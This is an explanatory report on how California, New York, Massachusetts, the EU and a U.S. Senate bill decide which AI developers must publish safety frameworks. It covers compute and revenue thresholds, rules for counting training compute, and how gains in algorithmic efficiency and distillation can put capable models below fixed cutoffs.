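# How AI bills decide which developers must publish safety frameworks

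## What a coverage threshold decides and how it is measured

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws regulating developers of the most capable artificial intelligence models, and legislators in other states and in Congress have proposed more. The American laws rely on publication, requiring a developer to post a safety framework on its website and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer assesses and limits the risk that its models contribute to a catastrophe.

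Very few people who work with AI have any reason to write a safety framework. A hospital that buys a chatbot doesn't, and neither does a student who trains a small network for a thesis. Each law therefore needs a test, called a coverage threshold, to pick out the developers its duties bind. The threshold is usually one or two numbers in the law's definitions. It can fail as training methods improve, because a developer can then reach the same capability with less computing. It can also fail if a firm divides itself into smaller entities that each fall below the threshold.

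### The duty to publish

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. The copy in the online archive AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier AI framework" as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

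The act lists ten subjects for the framework to cover. The core ones are the capability levels at which the developer would consider a model dangerous, how it tests for them, and what it does when a model reaches one. The list also includes outside assessors, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of the developer's internal use of its models. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and security details.

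The developer chooses its own danger levels and mitigations, since nothing on that list sets a safety standard. The law then requires the developer to comply with what it has published. The legislature concedes in its findings that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, so for them the coverage threshold determines whether the framework is legally binding.

SB 53 has two tiers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It must publish a short transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Only a "large frontier developer" must also publish a safety framework. This is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates (entities under common control), had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar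 year. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the amendments that added this second tier. They limited the framework requirement to large frontier developers and removed models below the compute threshold from the bill.

### Two errors and two aims

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on regulating AI. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), defines a threshold as a rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Thresholds are common in other fields of law. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets face heightened supervision, and businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties. But most risks vary continuously, so a fixed cutoff will always misclassify some developers.

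A threshold can err in two ways. It can miss a developer whose model is dangerous, or it can burden one whose model is harmless. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a low compute limit covers too many models, a high limit covers too few, and nobody knows enough about how risk grows with compute to say where the right balance lies. Bommasani and colleagues give examples of both errors for tests based on a firm's size. Such a test could miss the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built highly influential models while it was small, and could catch a huge company in another industry that is only trying AI out.

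A law can also miss developers if firms alone judge whether it applies to them, because many may conclude that it doesn't. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York as a warning of this, so they want outsiders to be able to check the quantity a threshold is based on.

Whether leaving out a particular developer counts as an error depends on the legislature's aim, and bills tend to blur two aims. One is to cover whoever leads the field at a given time. The other is to cover everyone whose models reach a fixed level of danger. California's SB 53 pursues the first aim and postpones the second, though its findings come close to stating both. In one finding, the legislature calls for legislation that tracks the frontier of research "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". In another, it acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the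 frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that additional legislation may be needed then.

The two aims cover much the same firms today, but that could change. Suppose a model that can help build a biological weapon takes 10^26 operations to train this year and 10^25 a few years later, by which time the leading developers train with 10^27. A legislature that wants to follow the leaders should then raise its cutoff from 10^26 to 10^27, while one that wants to cover every developer of such a model should lower it to 10^25. Heim and Koessler list reasons for moving a compute threshold in each direction and conclude that the right direction "is not obvious". Stating the aim would remove much of that difficulty, but few bills do so.

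### What a threshold can measure

Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible tests by whether they measure the developer, the cost of building the model, the model itself, or its impact after release. The table gives their examples and shows when a developer could first know the result of each test.

| Level | Example for AI | Example from another field of law | When the developer can know |
|---|---|---|---|
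| Developer | Head count or revenue | Partial exemption from keeping injury records for businesses with at most 10 employees | Before training |
| Cost | Training compute, or money spent on training | Permits for plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year | Before training, as an estimate |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | Limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | After training |
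| Impact | Number of commercial users | EU duties for online platforms with 45 million monthly users | After release |

Every test in the American bills fits this scheme. Tests of a firm's revenue or research spending are developer-level tests. Compute cutoffs and tests based on the market price of that computing are cost-level tests. A capability trigger is a model-level test, and a user count is an impact-level test. Some bills mix levels, including SB 53 and, in 2026, an Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act in Congress.

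The last column matters because a duty about how a developer trains a model is hard to impose on someone who learns only after release that the law applies. SB 53 deals with this by binding anyone who has "initiated the training" of a large enough model. This is workable because developers budget their computing in advance, which they cannot do with a test score. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes compute, revenue and spending as the more common thresholds in regulation, and says any threshold written into law should have "the capacity to be changed over time".

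Bommasani and colleagues would choose the level at which a threshold applies according to the law's purpose. A law meant to prevent misuse of a dangerous capability would test for that capability, while one meant to shelter start-ups would use head count or revenue. For safety laws, they call generic developer-level tests "generally undesirable" and say training compute should not be the only test. They consider tests of risk and impact promising, but regulators still lack evaluations they can trust and, for openly released models, any reliable count of users.

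SB 53 cites that report with approval and uses revenue, a developer-level test, in addition to compute. This combination answers half of the objection, since a supermarket chain with enormous revenue isn't covered unless it trains a frontier model. But a small firm with a dangerous model is still exempt, at least from the framework duty, even if the model exceeds the compute cutoff.

### Counting training compute

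Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, about 10,000 of these chips would need a year to reach 10^26 operations. In practice they would take longer, because no training run keeps its chips at full speed.

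For language models there is a shortcut that needs no knowledge of the hardware:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training uses for each token. The model first makes a prediction, which uses about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which uses about four more.

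Take DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024. The company gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, so:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

The formula counts only active parameters, the ones a model uses to process a given token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only a small part of them for each token. Putting all 671 billion into the formula would give about 6 × 10^25, which is eighteen times too high and would wrongly place the model above the EU's cutoff of 10^25.

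Even with the right inputs, the rule covers only the main training run. Developers then refine the model by fine-tuning it on selected examples and by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. SB 53 counts the operations used in these later stages. Heim and Koessler argue against counting them, partly because fine-tuning typically took about 1% of the main run's compute (14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of), and partly because downstream developers fine-tune models so often that constantly re-measuring compute would be impractical. Their figures date from 2024, before reinforcement learning became a major use of compute, so their argument that the later stages are small is now weaker.

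The same paper's figure for refinements made after the main training run is more troubling for compute cutoffs. Heim and Koessler report that these refinements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If a refinement takes few operations, counting them barely raises the total, even though the model has become far more capable. Another gap is the compute developers use to generate synthetic data with other models, which a recital of the EU AI Act includes but SB 53's definition doesn't mention.

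Heim and Koessler also note that there is no standard way to measure compute, but they think the details are not critical while the compute of the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. That seems right for the leading developers, who will pass any fixed cutoff within months whichever method they use. The method matters more to a firm that trains one model close to the cutoff and has to decide whether the law applies.

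Researchers disagree about how much a legislature should rely on this number. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds three camps: those who favour well-executed compute thresholds, those who reject them as poor proxies for risk, and those who accept them only in combination with a measure more closely tied to risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" but recommends it as an initial filter because it is relatively easy to measure. Heim and Koessler take the same view.

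The filter argument holds for only one of the two errors. A later evaluation can clear a harmless model that the filter catches, but a dangerous model that falls below the threshold gets no later evaluation unless the law gives someone the power to review it anyway.

### The California, New York and EU lines

California requires developers to publish a safety framework if they train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), as amended in 2026, uses the same two figures. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is about a thirtieth of the California and New York threshold and a third of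 the EU's.

Law firms' accounts of the New York act appear to conflict. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) describes a "large developer" as one that has trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute for such models. An account on JD Supra also gives compute-cost tests, including one of $5 million for models trained on a larger model's outputs. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) mentions only the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that the revenue test replaced the compute-based one.

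Senate Bill 8828, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed on 8 January, replaces the original article with a new one whose definition of a frontier model contains no cost condition. Governor Kathy Hochul has signed the bill, as MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reported on 27 March. The firms that give the $100 million figure are describing the earlier version. The bill also removes the special rule for models trained on a larger model's outputs, so New York now covers such a model only if the model itself exceeds 10^26 operations.

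The three jurisdictions differ more in who can change the threshold than in where it is set. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) notes that the EU's AI Office can adjust the threshold and designate models based on their capabilities, while the two states have no explicit provision for either. Sexton cites counts by the research group Epoch AI showing that at least 30 models had passed 10^25 operations by June 2025 and only a handful had passed 10^26. A projection for 2030 puts 239 models above 10^26, so that threshold would no longer single out the leading models.

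The Institute for Law & AI, in comments on the draft of the California report, argued that any threshold will become obsolete and that quick, regular and easy updating should be a core part of the design. But amendments to California's SB 53 removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. Instead, the California Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year under its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* process. It must try to ensure that "frontier model" still describes models at the frontier and "large frontier developer" still describes well-resourced firms. Its first recommendations to the legislature are due by 1 January 2027, and the legislature would have to pass a new law to change either threshold.

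## The 10^26-operation cutoff and the bills that copied it, 2023 to 2025

President Joe Biden's executive order on AI made 10^26 operations a legal cutoff in October 2023. Earlier that year, researchers who wanted frontier models regulated had offered the figure as an example of a simple test and estimated that this much computing would cost around $100 million. The order required less of developers than later bills would. A company developing a model above the cutoff had to tell the federal government about its training plans, its protection of the model's parameters against theft, and the results of its safety tests, but it didn't have to publish anything (Federal Register, 2023).

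The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models companies had to report and to update the definition regularly. The 10^26 cutoff applied only until the secretary did so. Models trained mainly on biological sequence data had a lower cutoff of 10^23 operations. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster that could theoretically reach 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days.

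In July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a general-purpose model above the cutoff. State Senator Scott Wiener, who put the same figure into California's SB 1047, saw that as a merit. In a letter quoted in ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, he argued that the cutoff excludes many models that, on current evidence, can't cause critical harm. On this reasoning, 10^26 was the next round number above the models people had already examined, and nobody had found that danger begins there.

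Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. But the Commerce Department used the 10^26-operation cutoff in a 2025 rule on exporting model parameters, and senators in Massachusetts and Washington put it into bills. The cutoff was chosen to cover future models, but by mid-2025 it applied to a handful of existing ones.

### Massachusetts: compute and cost together

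Senator Barry Finegold filed Senate Docket 1909 on 17 January 2025. The bill, the Massachusetts Senate's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025), covers a model in either of two cases:

- The developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations, and that computing would cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began.
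- The developer made it by fine-tuning a model that was already covered, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

Like SB 1047, the Massachusetts bill has one threshold for new models and another for further work on covered ones. To meet either threshold, a developer must exceed both a set amount of compute and a set cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, assuming a low rental price for chips. At that price, a developer could use up to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the Massachusetts bill applied.

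The fine-tuning rule leaves a gap because it applies only if the starting model was covered. Suppose one firm trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a second firm fine-tunes it with another 3 × 10^25. Training the finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total, but it isn't covered, because the first firm stayed below the main cutoff and the second didn't start from a covered model.

A developer that passes the test must write a safety framework (the bill calls it a "safety and security protocol") before it starts training, and publish a redacted copy. It must also hire an outside investigator every year, be able to shut the model down, and hold back any model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. For a violation that causes harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine can reach 5% of the model's compute cost the first time and 15% after that. If the compute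 cost $100 million, the first fine could reach $5 million. The coverage threshold and the fine both depend on compute, so a developer that undercounts it might escape the law, and would face a smaller fine if it didn't.

SD 1909 also requires the state's secretary of technology services and security to revise both compute figures by regulation at least once a year. From 2027, the statute would no longer contain any compute figure. The dollar amounts would stay in the statute and rise with inflation in Boston.

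On 16 October 2025 a committee of the Massachusetts Senate replaced that rule with a redraft, Senate Bill 2630, which follows California's SB 53 almost clause by clause. The redraft keeps 10^26, drops the cost condition and the separate fine-tuning rule, and adds California's $500 million revenue test. It was the second Massachusetts bill in a year to copy California. Unlike the first, it would require a new law to move the cutoff, because the attorney general could only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

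### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill: federal testing

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. It uses the same cutoff, requiring developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and to hand over code, training data and model parameters if the department asks for them. Developers may not release a system until they comply, and the penalty for violations is at least $1 million a day. The bill does not require them to write or publish a safety framework. The department reports its findings to the developer and sends Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

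The bill's coverage threshold depends only on compute, not on cost or revenue. A university or a start-up that trained a large enough model would have the same duties as Google. So would anyone who "substantially modifies" such a model for commercial use, and the bill sets no minimum compute for the modification.

The definitions don't make entirely clear which computing counts toward the cutoff. "Computing power" means the resources used to "train, validate, deploy, and run" AI models, but the cutoff applies to a system "trained using" more than 10^26 operations. A developer could reasonably exclude the computing used to serve its customers, but it is less clear whether it could also exclude test runs during development.

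The Secretary of Energy may propose a new definition, which takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* suggests that the clause exists because better training methods could leave risky systems below the cutoff. It is a weak remedy because Congress enacts a joint resolution the same way it enacts a bill, so the secretary gains little more than a formal way to ask for an amendment. The latest action listed in LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) is the bill's referral to the Senate commerce committee on the day it was introduced.

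### The case for counting compute

Legislators keep choosing compute largely because the alternatives are harder to apply. Toner and Fist, who wrote up a series of expert workshops for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), say compute is relatively easy to define, measure and verify. Heim and Koessler make the case for compute in more detail.

Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, so a law can impose duties that apply during training, such as protecting the parameters from theft. Regulators can also check the figure with a cloud company, which knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and can confirm this without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. Outsiders would need access to the model itself to check its capabilities.

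Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts test text. As loss falls, performance on practical tasks tends to rise. This makes the threshold hard to evade without weakening the model. A developer can make a model do worse on a particular test without making it much less useful, but halving the training compute with the same methods would produce a weaker model. Heim and Koessler regard savings from better methods as ordinary progress in the field, not evasion.

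Because compute is expensive, a compute cutoff keeps small developers out of the law without a separate exemption. Training costs rise roughly in proportion to operations, so if 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, 10^25 cost about $7 million. The protection therefore depends heavily on where the cutoff is set. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) noted that many companies had already spent more than $10 million on a training run, and guessed that the French company Mistral was one of them. Clark predicted that the EU, with its cutoff of 10^25, would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. The protection also weakens as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing one dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every two years.

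### Hooker's objection and the filter reply

In a July 2024 paper, Sara Hooker, who led the nonprofit research division of the AI company Cohere, found no clear scientific support for treating compute as a proxy for risk. Hooker called the thresholds then in use "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", as ABC News reported. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, so any fixed number will soon be out of date.

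Heim and Koessler think Hooker's paper lacks nuance about what thresholds are for, but they accept much of its premise. Compute predicts loss, loss predicts capability, and capability predicts risk, but each link is imperfect. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, though on some of those tasks performance improved again in even larger models. An ability can also appear suddenly while loss is falling smoothly. The link between capability and risk is the weakest, because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, raised a related problem in the ABC News article when he said that a small model in a very popular product may do more harm than a huge one that few people use.

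Heim and Koessler reply that compute should serve only as a first filter. They want crude measures like compute to trigger light duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model, and the test results to determine any heavier ones. They compare this to American environmental rules, under which a pollutant above a set concentration leads to a full risk assessment. The EU AI Act similarly lets a developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

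How well this answers Hooker depends on the duties a law attaches to the number. Biden's order required only reports, so it fits the filter idea closely. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill fits it in part, because it requires testing, the kind of duty Heim and Koessler would attach to a compute cutoff. But developers must stay in the programme however reassuring their results are. SD 1909 fits worst, since every covered developer must pay for annual outside investigations whatever its own tests show. Publishing a safety framework costs little by comparison, especially for firms that already have one, so it matters less if a law limited to that duty covers some harmless models.

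A compute filter doesn't catch dangerous models below the cutoff, and Heim and Koessler rely on a forecast to address those models. They expected the relationship between compute and risk to change gradually, giving regulators time to adjust. They also doubted that refinements after the main training run would let a model match others trained with orders of magnitude more compute. Their forecast doesn't help if efficiency improves faster than legislators amend their laws.

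### What goes into the total

Toner and Fist raise a different worry, which is that heavy duties would give developers a reason to count creatively. American financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, and many people respond by breaking a large payment into several smaller ones. AI developers have more room for this than bank customers do, because a project uses compute for many things besides the main training run:

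- **Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning** follow the main run, which is called pretraining.
- **Synthetic data** is training text that another model writes.
- **Discarded runs** include failed attempts and finished versions that the developer decided not to use.
- **Teacher models** are stronger models whose outputs the developer uses to train the final one, a method called distillation.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published guidelines on counting training compute in May 2024. According to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025), the guidelines count only end-to-end training and let the calculation vary with context. They leave out recomputation (repeating earlier calculations because storing the results would take too much memory) and discarded branches of development. Heim and Koessler recommend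 following the Forum's guidance.

Casper and colleagues' first rule would count all the technical costs and compute that a developer spends making a model, even if the final model didn't strictly need them. They argue that developers will otherwise move work into whatever category is exempt. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of a teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, whose outputs had improved V3 considerably. DeepSeek hadn't published R1's cost, so the claim that the true total was "much greater" is an inference.

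They allow two exemptions. The first covers the compute behind open models and datasets that a developer downloads for free, partly because that compute is often impossible to trace. Regulators could still count anything the same developer had released in the previsix months or so, to stop a firm from publishing its own half-finished model and then treating it as a free download. The second covers work that only reduces risk, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. Without this exemption, a developer near the cutoff would have a reason to do less safety work.

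Casper and colleagues also propose that developers be allowed to use reasonable estimates but have to file an itemised report that auditors can check, and that governments revise the standards every three or six months. Exceeding either the cost or the compute limit would be enough to trigger their rule, whereas SD 1909 requires both. Generating text with a model takes a lot of compute but costs less than paying people to write it, which takes none. A developer could therefore avoid SD 1909 by staying below either limit, but would have to stay below both to avoid the proposed rule.

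Both sets of rules come from interested parties. The Forum represents companies that would have to comply, while Schreier works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for SB 1047. Scaling laws relate a model's performance to its pretraining compute, and Heim and Koessler say there is no empirical basis for a cutoff based on a larger total. Failed runs don't make the final model more dangerous, so counting them weakens the link between compute and capability that justified a compute cutoff. But developers use teacher models and synthetic data to improve the final model. A legislature could therefore count those two and leave out failed runs, though it would need a way to tell a failed run from a useful experiment.

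### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. Using the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the main run takes:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations

Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning add a quarter of the main run's total, or 1.8 × 10^25 operations. The developer had earlier trained a teacher model with a trillion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which took 9 × 10^25. The teacher then generated 10 trillion of the 30 trillion training tokens. Generating text takes only about two operations per parameter per token, so this added 2 × 10^25. The developer also abandoned one attempt at the main run about a fifth of the way through, which used 1.4 × 10^25.

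| Counting rule | What it includes | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heim and Koessler | Main run only | 7.2 × 10^25 | No |
| California's SB 53 and Massachusetts's Senate Bill 2630 | Main run, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | 9.0 × 10^25 | No |
| Recital of the EU AI Act | The same, plus synthetic data | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Casper and colleagues | The same, plus the teacher model and the abandoned run | 2.1 × 10^26 | Yes |

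The project used more than twice the cutoff, but under California's rule the developer could truthfully report a total 10% below it, and the teacher model, at 9 × 10^25, would also be below it. SD 1909 has a cost condition too. At $70 million per 10^26 operations, the total in the third row would cost about $77 million, too little for the bill to cover the model. The full count would cost about $150 million, which is enough. SD 1909 doesn't say which activities to include.

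Each developer would also calculate its own training compute, and neither SD 1909 nor the Hawley-Blumenthal bill requires a developer that puts itself below the cutoff to show its calculation to anyone. The Secretary of Energy can demand details of a training run, but only from developers that are already covered. SD 1909 does require operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who use enough computing to train a covered model, and to keep records for the attorney general. Those records would help to check the calculation of a start-up that rents its chips, but not that of a company that trains in its own data centres.

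## What gains in algorithmic efficiency do to a fixed compute cutoff

A fixed compute cutoff could cover the wrong developers even if a regulator checked every developer's compute count, because the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year. This improvement comes from better training methods and better data. Researchers call it a gain in algorithmic efficiency and measure it by how much less compute a developer needs to match an older model.

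### The formula

Suppose that a certain capability takes C operations to train today, and that efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. After t years, the same capability takes:

C / g^t operations

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. At g = 3, a capability that needed 10^26 operations needs 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. The requirement falls to 10^25, the EU's cutoff, after t years, when g^t = 10, so t = log 10 / log g. This takes about 25 months at g = 3, 15 months at g = 6 and 10 months at g = 16.

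The choice of g therefore matters a lot to a legislature that revisits its cutoff every two years. At g = 3, a developer would need a ninth of the original compute after two years. At g = 16, it would need 1/256, or about 4 × 10^23 operations, which would cost roughly $270,000 at the price Heim and Koessler assumed.

### How researchers estimate g

Researchers infer g from lists of models whose training compute, capability and release date they know or can guess.

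Estimates usually start from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), that paper used 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. This makes g, the factor by which efficiency grows each year, about 2.7, which most people round to 3. The data run from 2012 to 2023 and cover only pretraining.

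Two other figures seem to confirm this estimate, though one is weak evidence about training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, compares the estimate with a guess of 4 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a figure of 3 based on the falling price of open models. The price-based figure measures the cost of running a model rather than training it.

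Most benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) become too easy within a year or two, so no single one can track progress for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to get around this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. Their method predicts each score from the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty, which lets them compare models that never took the same test. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

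They then assumed that:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from adding compute while keeping the same methods and data, and b is the quality of those methods and data. To find k, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. Compute needs therefore fell each year by a factor of:

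exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This figure is based on only twelve Llama models. The first two families give 5 and 4, but Llama 3.1 gives 20. Llama 3.1 has a lower k, so the calculation attributes less of the progress to compute and more to efficiency. Ho and colleagues can't explain the difference, and their full range for g is 1 to 50.

The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The paper measures catch-up, meaning how quickly the minimum training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. It groups models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score level, it estimates g by fitting a line through the models that set new records for low compute.

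Those values run from about 2 to about 30,000, and so wide a range casts doubt on them. The median is 16 and a weighted average is close to 60. After considering other evidence, the researcher estimates 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

A critic in the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When the researcher removed both, the median stayed at 16× per year and the average fell to 44×, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections remained, including that developers may have tuned later models to the benchmarks and that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, move some of the compute from training to use. Even so, the critic thought 3× per year was too low an estimate for catch-up progress, and predicted that the compute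 needed for one score would fall about thirteenfold in the following year.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Its author, who worked on some of the earlier estimates, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and cites an argument that one of those estimates could be up to nine times too fast.

| Estimate | What it covers | g | Time for 10^26 to become 10^25 |
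|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 paper | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | About 3 | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models, without distilled ones | 6 (1 to 50) | 15 months (7 months to never) |
| Epoch AI | All training compute | 10 (2 to 50) | 12 months (7 to 40) |
| MIRI, median | Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | 16 | 10 months |
| MIRI, researcher's view | Catch-up, including the next year | 20 (2 to 200) | 9 months (5 to 40) |

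Catch-up is the right measure for a law that aims to cover everyone whose models reach a fixed level of danger, because such a law must cover imitators, who can copy published methods and train on a leader's outputs. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models to isolate the effect of a model's own training run. That was sensible for their purpose, but it also excluded many imitators. A drafter who assumes g = 3 is relying on data that end in 2023 and leave out everything after pretraining, so something nearer 10 is a safer assumption. But Tadepalli, writing in October 2026, still found that estimates of efficiency progress differed by an order of magnitude.

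### Capable models below the line

The clearest example of catch-up involves Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI puts its training compute at about 5 × 10^26 operations, which is the largest known run and five times the American cutoff. In MIRI's data, it was the first model to score 65 on the Artificial Analysis index. Less than three months later, on 29 September, DeepSeek released an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9. Epoch estimates that it used 3.8 × 10^24 operations, about 130 times less than Grok 4. That is about 4% of the American cutoff and also below the EU's lower one.

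This comparison exaggerates the general trend. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Andrew Lohn of CSET said that xAI had "tried to brute force their way to a result", so Grok 4 was easy to match with less compute. The compute estimates also mostly leave out work done after pretraining, and an average of ten general benchmarks doesn't test whether a model can help build a weapon. Still, a law with a 10^26 cutoff would cover only one of these two models.

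A model can also fall below the cutoff on the day it is released, without any later gains in efficiency. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after Grok 3 and scored in the same band on the index. Epoch estimates that training took 4.6 × 10^26 operations for Grok 3 and 3.4 × 10^25 for Claude. MIRI's researcher treats this pair as a distortion in the data, because training efficiency did not improve tenfold in a week. For a coverage threshold, the pair is an ordinary misclassification, since one model was well above the cutoff and an equally capable one was well below it.

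Even the industry's best-known models may not have passed 10^26. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, though GPT-5 does better on a range of benchmarks. Epoch estimates GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25, but it inferred that figure from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 3 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. California's legislature passed SB 53 a month after GPT-5's release. Under that law, reinforcement learning counts toward a model's total compute, which might have taken GPT-5 over 10^26, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

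*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al.) estimates that better methods and data would raise models' scores on its capability scale by about 0.3 units a year even if training compute stayed fixed. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart on that scale. A developer that kept every training run at 9 × 10^25 operations, below the cutoff, would make a gain of that size in about three and a half years, or two to ten years across the paper's range of estimates. A law that tests only compute would never apply to that developer.

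### Distillation, reinforcement learning and run-time compute

A tenfold efficiency gain every year is hard to explain by better algorithms alone. An Epoch AI author points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so this rate would imply a millionfold improvement between two models with fairly similar designs. The author thinks most of the gain came from better data, including text generated by stronger models.

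Distillation, which trains a smaller student model on a stronger teacher's outputs, is the most direct way for an efficiency gain to bring a model under a fixed cutoff. Epoch's example is DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took about 3% of the compute to train. If that ratio held for a teacher trained with 10^26 operations, the student would need about 3 × 10^24. BERT was tiny by current standards, so the ratio may well not hold. Whatever the ratio, neither California nor New York counts a teacher's compute toward the student's total.

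Distillation requires access to a good teacher model. A company can slow distillation by refusing service to a competitor, as Anthropic reportedly did when it cut off OpenAI employees. It can't do that once it has published the model's parameters.

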